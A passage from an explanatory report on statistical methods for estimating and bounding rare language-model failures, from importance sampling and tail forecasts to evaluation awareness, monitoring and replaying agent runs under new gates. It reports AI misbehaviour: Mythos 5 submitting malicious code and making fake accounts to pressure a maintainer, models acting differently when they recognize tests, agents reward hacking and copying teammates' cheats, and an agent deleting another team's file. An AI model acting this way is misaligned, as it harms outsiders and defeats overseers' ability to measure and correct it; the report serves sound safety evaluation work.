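Ordinary sampling needs a sample size of about three divided by the true rate, because the main risk is seeing no failures. For the three-word event at one in 800,000, the method needed about 1,200 samples instead of 2.4 million, but including training, the overall saving was a factor of 35. For common events, the training required outweighs the saving.

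A factor of ten is also a wide margin. With only 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for the rarest single-word events in GPT-2 Small were, on average, within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. These errors in point estimates were measured on events with known rates, so they can't serve as a confidence interval for a different failure.

Underestimates are most likely when the training signal favors only some of the routes to failure. Suppose the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting a database. Rewarding only one method of gaining permissions could leave the other methods out of the sample. If the signal instead rewarded every attempt to delete data, the sample would include many harmless attempts that lack permission, but the tester could count those as non-failures. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a signal that is too broad over one that is too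 narrow.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, avoid weights. They mix the next-token scores of the original model and a less safe version in different proportions, measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model's rate. In their tests, once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as the original's share increased. For example, if mixtures with a 50%, 60% and 70% share of the original complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the estimated rate for the original would be one in a million.

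With 100 samples per mixture, the lowest nonzero rate a tester can record is 1%. Estimating a rate of one in a million would therefore require extending the line another four orders of magnitude. If the real curve flattened out over that range, the estimate would be too low.

They tested the method on requests that Qwen 3 4B had never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to distinguish requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from those that produced none. The method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. It also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew directly from the less safe model, without the adjustments Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

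The test measured how well the method ranked requests by risk, so the result would be the same even if every estimate were ten times too low. The 30-fold saving therefore can't be compared directly with Yang and colleagues' savings, which refer to errors in the rate itself.

A comment on the post describes how such an underestimate could arise. Suppose the original model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe version often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". The extrapolated rate of insults would be about one in a million, which is about one-eleventh of the true rate.

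### From an estimate to bounds

Importance sampling can produce a certified lower bound even when the weights vary widely. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 times the true rate or more. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower bound. For the bound to hold, the tester has to fix the altered model before drawing the final samples, calculate the probabilities exactly, and use a judge that never counts a non-failure as a failure.

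Dividing by 20 is cautious, and splitting the samples into five independent batches allows a smaller divisor. The chance that all five estimates are at least 1.82 times the true rate is at most (1/1.82)^5, or 5%, so the smallest of them divided by 1.82 is also a valid lower bound. Extrapolating along a line doesn't guarantee a valid bound because its estimates needn't be correct on average.

An upper bound requires a limit on the weight of every possible failure, including the ones that never appeared. In the even example above, no failure has a weight above 0.000005. If 20 of 100 altered samples fail, the one-sided upper bound on the altered model's failure rate is 28%, so the original's rate is at most 0.28 × 0.000005, or 1.4 in a million. To get the same bound for a real model, a tester would have to prove that the alteration makes every failure at least 200,000 times as likely. GPT-2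 Small can produce about 10^47 different sequences of ten tokens, so the tester could not check them one by one.

Until someone can prove such a limit, testers have to get the upper bound from ordinary sampling. Suppose 10,000 ordinary runs contain no failures and importance sampling gives an estimate of one in a million. The tester can report a lower bound of one in 20 million and an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, each at 95% confidence, with at least 90% confidence that both hold. The report should also include the estimate, but not in place of the upper bound, which is 300 times as high.

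To support a lower figure, the tester can show that the method finds failures it wasn't designed around. For example, a different team can plant a rare failure of known frequency as a positive control. The tester can also build two altered models in different ways, draw half the samples from each, and use the average of their two probabilities as q(y) in the weights. If one model makes failure A common and the other makes failure B common, neither failure will have an extreme weight. A third type of failure that both models rarely produce would still be missing from the samples.

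## Forecasting the worst case at deployment scale

If a model fails with probability p on each use, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A failure rate too low to show up in testing can still cause many failures in use:

| True failure rate | Chance of a failure in 10,000 tests | In a million uses | In a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
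| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 1% |

People send language models billions of prompts a day, as Angell and colleagues point out. A model that fails once in a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. To have a 95% chance of no failures in a billion uses, a model needs a failure rate below about 1 in 20 billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take nearly 60 billion test runs without a failure.

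The p in the formula is an average over all the prompts people send, but for someone who repeats a single prompt, that prompt's own failure rate matters. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the effect of such repetition by estimating how failure rates vary across prompts. It recommends using most of the samples on the prompts that fail least often, because they determine how the total grows after many attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 samples to forecast how often attackers would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

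### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A harder problem is to forecast the risk from prompts that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with elicitation probabilities. An ordinary test records only whether each prompt caused a failure, but elicitation probabilities also show which prompts came closest. The method, developed mainly at Anthropic, has five steps:

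1. Draw test prompts at random from the kind of prompts expected in use, and measure each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 counts as roughly a 1-in-1,000 prompt, and the tenth highest as a 1-in-100 prompt.
4. Fit a straight line, log(rarity) = aψ + b, where rarity is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
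5. Extend the line to rarer prompts and convert the scores back to probabilities.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10^−6, and the riskiest has one of 10^−4. For simplicity, let the line pass through just these two points. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4 as prompts become ten times rarer, and a straight line means that it keeps shrinking by the same factor, 1.5:

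| Share of prompts at least this risky | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume it follows the Gumbel distribution, one of the three, whose upper tail is straight on this plot. They justify this choice by analogy to how models improve during training, so the case for it depends mostly on how well the forecasts perform.

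They forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 1 in 60.
- Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. On the same line, about one prompt in 2.4 billion would exceed 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

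If the line describes all the prompts, the aggregate risk in the example is about 12% for 100,000 prompts and nearly 75% for a million. This is much higher than the worst-query risk because the small risks from many prompts add up. A developer who looked only for prompts that reliably cause failures would miss most of this risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test forecasts of misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability that a Claude model would answer with a specific harmful sentence or a key word from it. They made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked most of the forecasts against sets of up to 90,000. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

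| Measure | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Across all settings, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a higher figure of 86%, which applies to forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Even the 72% figure makes the method look more reliable than it is. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 2,000.

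The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, whose underestimates also tended to be larger.

A single sentence is just one of many possible harmful answers, so Jones and colleagues also sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The method's average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst tested prompt would also be the worst in use gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later prompt did, the method correctly predicted this in 75% of cases.

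Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set a model up for a particular job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Its advantage was much smaller on questions where no tested system prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, with errors of 14 and 18 points. A developer would most need a forecast for those questions.

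Sampling hundreds of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so both Angell and colleagues and Parulekar and Liu suggest using their single-prompt methods to estimate the elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues tried this with 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Estimates for 30% of the prompts gave a good forecast of the worst case among the other 70%. This was an easier test than forecasting at deployment scale, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both.

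### Putting an interval around the forecast

A 95% upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time, so a forecast that is too low 34% of the time is only a point estimate. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work, but a developer could use the errors in earlier forecasts to set a margin, much like the safety margin on a capability score. If the worst of 19 earlier forecasts was 40 times too low, multiplying the new forecast by 40 gives a 95% upper bound, under the same random-draw assumption. If the errors were as large as those in the misuse tests, the multiplier could be too large for the bound to be useful.

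Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) provide another starting point in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* by splitting the forecast error into parts. One part is noise, which arises because the test and the deployment each contain a random selection of prompts. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from a scale factor that depends on how steeply the model's risk scores rise. A tester can therefore simulate many tests and deployments with a perfectly straight tail, record the errors and calculate an interval from them.

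The interval is wide even in this ideal case. For a deployment 20 times as large as the test, one standard deviation of noise has the same effect as misjudging the deployment's size by a factor of about 15. In the earlier example, the forecast for 20,000 prompts is 1 in 230, and the range within one standard deviation is about 1 in 30 to 1 in 6,000. A 95% interval would be wider. These figures assume that the forecasts have been corrected for a tendency to be too high. That tendency may explain why fewer than half of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

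The simulated interval leaves out two other errors. The true tail may curve away from the line, or the test may contain none of the riskiest kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They found large underestimates, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

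A tester can avoid assumptions about the tail by applying the rule of three to the prompts. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has an elicitation probability above 50%, the 95% upper bound on the share of such prompts is 0.3%, or about 270 in 90,000. In the worked example, this bound is about seven million times the forecast of one in 2.4 billion, so the forecast is that low almost entirely because it assumes the line stays straight.

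### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum mainly propose training the model to make the straight-line forecast more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment from the highest scores in the test, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error.

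This training can make a model more dangerous because raising the risk of some prompts may bring the scores closer to a line. In one trial, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of the unwanted behavior rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment meant to raise a prompt's risk score.

The main language-model experiment was a password game. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, was told never to reveal a password, and each prompt was an attempt to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks that a search program had optimized against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The researchers trained on 33 passwords and evaluated the forecasts on seven others.

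The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, which made the typical error roughly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both methods reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The new training did no better than ordinary training there, reducing the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training. After a correction for each method's typical forecast error, however, the reduction was 52 times for the new training and 26 times for ordinary training.

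The gains were smaller when Schwarzer and Niekum used a version meant to change the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, so the typical error on those real prompts fell by a little under half.

Training on a risk score can also teach a model to fail in ways the score doesn't measure. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so a trained model might have learned to reveal the password later. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token. The trained version didn't leak it in any of its replies.

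The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the most capable models. The method also needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts during training. This extra work is most worthwhile for a developer who will need many later forecasts from small tests. Those forecasts would still need a margin, because the training penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally.

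### How many answers before an unsafe one

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) calculates, for each prompt, a lower bound on the number of answers a model gives up to and including the first unsafe one. If the bound is 500, the first unsafe answer should come no earlier than the 500th. The method does not assume a shape for the tail.

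They first sample 500 answers to each of many prompts and train a second model to predict the waiting time for an unsafe answer from the prompt alone. Its predictions may be poor, so they use a separate set of calibration prompts to make the predictions more cautious, until the estimated share of prompts with an unsafe answer earlier than predicted is at most 10%. This kind of correction, based on errors in held-out data, is called conformal prediction.

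A model might answer some prompts millions of times before giving an unsafe answer. To generate fewer answers, Davidov and colleagues skip some calibration prompts at random and stop sampling the others at a limit. They give the sampled prompts extra weight to make up for the skipped ones. They have to choose the limits and the chances of skipping before seeing any answers, because adjusting them in response to the answers would invalidate the calibration.

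The target is 90% coverage, but the formal guarantee is weaker because it allows for bad luck in the calibration data. The allowance depends on the number of calibration prompts and on the largest weight, γ:

guaranteed coverage = 90% − √( (2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / number of calibration prompts )

Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because of an unlucky calibration set. With about 20,000 calibration prompts and δ at 5%, the guaranteed coverage is about 87% if every weight is 1 and about 72% if the largest weight is 10. In the experiments, actual coverage was close to 90% at every sampling budget.

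The guarantee is an average over new prompts from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. The bounds could hold for every harmless prompt and fail for every dangerous one if dangerous prompts make up at most 10% of the total. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting the prompts with especially high or low bounds and assuming 90% coverage for that group. This seriously limits developers who want to use the bounds to decide which prompts need extra checks.

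Their test on real data used about 30 million answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, and an automatic classifier labeled the toxic ones. They trained the predictor on about 25 million of those answers. Once calibrated, the predictor can give a bound for a new prompt without sampling any answers. But every bound from their best method was below 2,400 answers. If answers are independent, a 90% bound of 2,400 corresponds to a failure rate of about 1 in 23,000, which is far too high to rule out failures over a billion uses.

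### When users adapt

All the guarantees and forecasts above assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Suppose one kind of prompt causes a failure half the time but makes up only one in a million uses. A billion uses would contain about 500 of these failures. If someone published the prompt and its share rose to one in 1,000, a billion uses would contain about 500,000, although 99.9% of use would be the same as before.

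In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training on the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of about 59, but the training required examples of the deployment attacks, and a developer won't have examples of attacks that don't exist yet.

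Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who write all their prompts in advance. A real attacker can read a refusal, reword the request and keep whatever works, so later prompts are likely to be riskier than earlier ones. Angell and colleagues found that even a simple rewording can raise the risk sharply. Davidov and colleagues' guarantee allows each answer to depend on earlier ones, so it can cover adaptive attackers, but only if the attackers in the calibration data adapted in the same way.

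Developers can also update their estimates after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among incoming prompts and repeating the forecast when that probability changes. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) bounds the number of interactions before an event and updates those bounds as new results arrive. Neither approach can respond to a new attack until people have started using it, which may be too late if a single failure would be catastrophic.

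## From behavior in tests to behavior in use

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever someone asks it to clean up a shared server, and never otherwise. These requests make up one in a million of a tester's inputs but one in ten of the inputs people send in use. In 1,000 test runs, the tester has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. If so, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That bound applies only to inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. The failure rate in use is 10%, and it would be 100% if people sent only these requests.

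Getting from test results to a limit on use requires a transfer assumption, which links the rate measured in tests to the rate in use. The simplest is that the two rates are equal. A weaker version assumes that the model fails equally often on each kind of input in both places, and that no kind is more than c times as common in use as in the tests. Then:

rate in use ≤ c × rate in tests

If c is 10, 1,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 3% on the rate in use. In the server example c is 100,000, so the formula gives a bound far above 100%, which is no help.

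According to Kaur, inferring a model's behavior in use from its behavior in tests requires enough runs, test inputs that represent real use, and robustness that extends beyond the particular test items. Running more tests helps only with the first requirement. A limit on c addresses how well the inputs represent real use. The robustness requirement fails if the model has learned to pass those particular items or recognizes the test.

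### Runs the model recognized as tests

Suppose a model completes 1,000 runs without failing but recognizes 100 of them as tests. The evaluator wants to know how often the model would fail on these inputs if it believed they were all real. The 900 runs it didn't recognize as tests provide direct evidence. If it had believed the other 100 were real, it could have failed in any number of them, from none to all.

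Partial identification, an approach the economist Charles Manski developed, reports the full range of values compatible with the data when part of the data is uninformative. Here the 900 informative runs put an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate for 90% of the inputs. For the other 10%, the rate could be anything up to 100%:

upper limit = 0.9 × 0.33% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.3%

Counting all 1,000 runs as informative would give a limit of 0.3%. A bigger test hardly helps. With 100,000 clean runs and the same share of recognized tests, the limit is still just over 10%. The calculation also treats 10% as the exact share of runs recognized as tests. To allow for sampling error, the evaluator can count every recognized run as a failure and compute the usual one-sided bound for 100 failures in 1,000, which is 11.7%.

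Further assumptions or new data narrow the range:

| What the evaluator adds | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| The model would have misbehaved in at most half of the recognized runs | 5.3% |
| More realistic reruns of the 100 inputs, of which 60 go unrecognized and are clean | 4.3% |
| Without recognition, the failure rate on the 100 inputs would be at most ten times the rate on the others | 0.6% |
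| Recognition made no difference | 0.3% |

Only the reruns add new evidence. The other rows depend on judgments about what the model would have done, and the lowest limits come from the most optimistic judgments.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is now common enough to matter. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues as evidence that models can tell a test from deployment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) highlights figures from Anthropic's own audits. In these audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for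 Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, in either direction or size. Without one, an evaluator who treats those transcripts as unknown gets an upper limit of at least 43%, however clean the results. The evaluator can't assume that recognition made no difference either, because the score counts only cases where it appeared to affect a choice.

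### AISI's study of the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and with Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

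In October, AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

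A model may attack because it thinks the outsiders are simulated and nobody would be hurt, which makes the measured attack rate too high. It may also hold back because it thinks someone is testing its alignment, which makes the rate too low. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning. If an evaluator treated all those runs as unknown, the range for the model's attack rate would be 89 percentage points wide.

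The newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the drop.

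Awareness could explain the whole difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 only if it held Opus 5.5 back in about 60% of its runs. That is possible, because measured awareness depends heavily on the method. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer models did so more often. The question may itself prompt the idea, so the true share probably lies between the two measures. In a clean test, the upper limit would be about 2% using the first measure and about 45% using the second.

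If awareness affected Opus 5.5 in only 36% of runs, as in Anthropic's audits, its attack rate without awareness would be at most about 39%, counting each scenario as one observation. Even in that worst case, Opus 5.5 would be safer than Mythos 5 in these scenarios. But the audits used different tests, so this comparison also assumes that the 36% figure applies to these scenarios.

GPT-5.5's clean record may not carry over to a setting with fewer obstacles or to a more capable successor, because when it didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the exercise. Opus 4.8's reasoning also mostly cited obstacles, and the model reached its context limit, the most text it can handle at once, in 153 of 200 runs.

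A second experiment shows that a model's answers about right and wrong may not predict its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models showed a similar gap, although in three of them it was slight or absent when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

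Discarding failures because the model called its surroundings simulated would be a mistake. Mythos 5 was wrong about that in the original incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. OpenAI has found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating failures as important evidence even when the model calls its surroundings simulated, which is sensible if models can also mistake real use for a simulation.

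### Twenty-five scenarios

Even when a model can't tell that it is being tested, a test covers only a few of the situations the model will meet. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a large file that another team was using.

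Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. How much more runs would help depends on how the cheating is spread across scenarios. The table gives the standard error of a 62.8% score in two extreme cases, in percentage points:

| Runs per scenario | Same rate in every scenario | Always cheats in some, never in others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.14 | 9.7 |

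In the last column, extra runs add no information, as with repeated answers to a single prompt, so only new scenarios would narrow the interval. Most models probably fall between the two columns. Anyone who has the 25 separate rates can estimate the standard error by dividing their standard deviation by 5, the square root of 25.

The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be an accident of which scenarios Gray Swan chose. But GPT-6.2 Astra's low score is weaker evidence about its behavior in new situations than it looks. An average of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean a rate of 0.8% in every scenario, or 20% in one and zero in the rest. No scenario can have had a rate above about 21%, because that alone would have raised the average past 0.8%. Since none of the 25 exceeded that rate, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that would exceed it is 11%. This bound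 assumes that the 25 are a random sample of the situations agents meet in use, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote them.

Small changes to a situation can greatly affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest warning. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions, so no single correction factor would convert every model's rate under one set of instructions into its rate under another.

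An agent's behavior can also depend on what its teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of teammates' work, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. If a test includes only agents working alone, no finite value of c covers agents working in teams.

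### Using real traffic

A developer that knows what people ask its model to do can reweight the test results to match. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test runs are short tasks with 9 failures, and 100 are long tasks with 10 failures. The overall rate is 1.9%. If long tasks make up 40% of real use, the reweighted estimate is:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

If the same test had produced no failures, the upper bound would be 1.2% instead of 0.3%, because long tasks are four times as common in use as in the test.

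Reweighting assumes that the model fails as often in use as in tests on each kind of task, and that the test includes every kind. If the test leaves out tasks that make up 5% of use, the estimate becomes a range from 4.4% to 9.4%. The first assumption is harder to check, since long tasks in use may differ from those in tests in ways the developer's categories don't capture.

Replaying real traffic avoids the need for categories. The tester takes a random sample of recorded conversations and has the new model write the next reply. This assumes that future requests will resemble the recorded ones, and that the new model would have reached the same point in the conversation even though an older model wrote the earlier replies. For agents, the tester also has to simulate the tools, and a poor simulation can show the model that it is being tested. OpenAI has simulated deployment using internal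 traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misbehavior.

Monitoring live use removes the gap between test and use for the period monitored, and can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behavior appeared only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review. To calculate a failure rate from the failures detected, the developer has to know how many the monitor misses. A model's own reasoning can cause the monitor to miss more. In one incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.

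Anthropic's search for more incidents shows how uncertain a monitor's sensitivity can be. Its first search missed one. A second, covering about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, found all four known incidents and no others as severe. If the four are typical, the 95% lower bound on the second search's sensitivity is only 47%, so it could have missed about as many incidents as it found.

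Public complaints provide examples of misbehavior but not its rate. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 121 of the reports severe. None of the 3,607 has been verified, and nobody knows how many uses they came from or how many failures went unreported.

### Recorded runs of a changed agent

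Companies often change agents that are already in use. For example, a company might add a gate, which blocks any action that a monitoring model scores as too risky. *AGENT-RISK*, published in October 2026, sets out how much the agent's old records can establish about the changed version. The company replays each recorded run under the new rule until the first step at which the rule would have acted differently. There are three possible results:

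- The new rule never acts differently, so the recorded outcome stands.
- It stops the run. The company applies a value it declared in advance, such as counting the task as failed while still counting any harm done before the stop.
- It acts differently and the agent continues, for example by trying again after a refusal. The record can't show what happens next, so the company has to find matching cases, rerun the agent from a saved copy of that moment, or treat the outcome as unknown.

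Treating the outcome of these runs as unknown gives a range, as it did for the recognized tests. The company counts all these runs as harmless for the lower limit and as harmful for the upper limit.

Zhao and colleagues tried this with 7,200 recorded runs of a command-line agent and two gates that let the agent retry. They then ran the agent live with each gate to check the results. The table shows the share of runs with harm, meaning an action that broke the sandbox's rules. The ranges do not include sampling error.

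| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Records alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Records plus reruns from saved copies | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The rule approved a gate only if the 95% upper bound on harm was at most 25% and the lower bound on task success was at least 37%. The existing records alone were not enough to decide either case. With reruns, the rule approved gate 2 and rejected gate 1, as it did on the live results. Since the records already existed, the reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. In all four comparisons of this kind, live harm was higher than the reruns predicted, by up to about one percentage point, so a company close to its harm limit should allow for that difference.

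The replay method assumes that nothing else in the system changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new rule before it acts. Reruns also require the saved copies to behave like the live system. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 runs, more than the replay had predicted. Test results apply only to the signs of oversight that the tests included.

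The records also have to contain the right details, such as the step at which harm occurred. In one test of a gate that stops the agent, the lowest upper limit on harm that the records could support was 6.4% with that detail and 15.9% without it, because the harm might have come before the gate stopped the agent.

Old records are least useful when the company replaces the model. In the experiment that tested this, the new model reproduced none of the 99 recorded runs, so replaying them established nothing about its risk. The company would need matching cases, bounds or new runs from the first step.

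## What developers report and what official rules ask for

AI companies publish most of their test results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe the models' capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for an overall assessment of the risk from its models. To calculate an interval from either kind of document, a reader needs at least the number of runs, the number of failures and some description of how the tester carried out the runs.

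### Counts that developers publish

Kaur looked for these figures in nine public disclosures, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, Anthropic's documents on Claude 2, Claude 3 and Claude 4, and reports on Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models. Only one result gave both the exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the nine described how failures clustered. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the newest document it covers dates from May 2025, so it can't show how often developers give counts now.

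One alignment result from October 2026 includes both the number of runs with unsanctioned actions and the total number of runs. Anthropic wrote, "In nine of AISI's 43 evaluation runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions". That is 21%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. Anthropic also described the test conditions. If all 43 runs used the same exercise, the interval applies only to that exercise.

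Capability results can be harder to use. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound (METR, 2026). The model completed some tasks that no public model METR had tested could complete, and METR was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities" of Mythos 5 because it didn't have enough hard tasks ready to use. METR didn't report how many of the 38 tasks the model completed, so readers can't calculate an interval even for this set.

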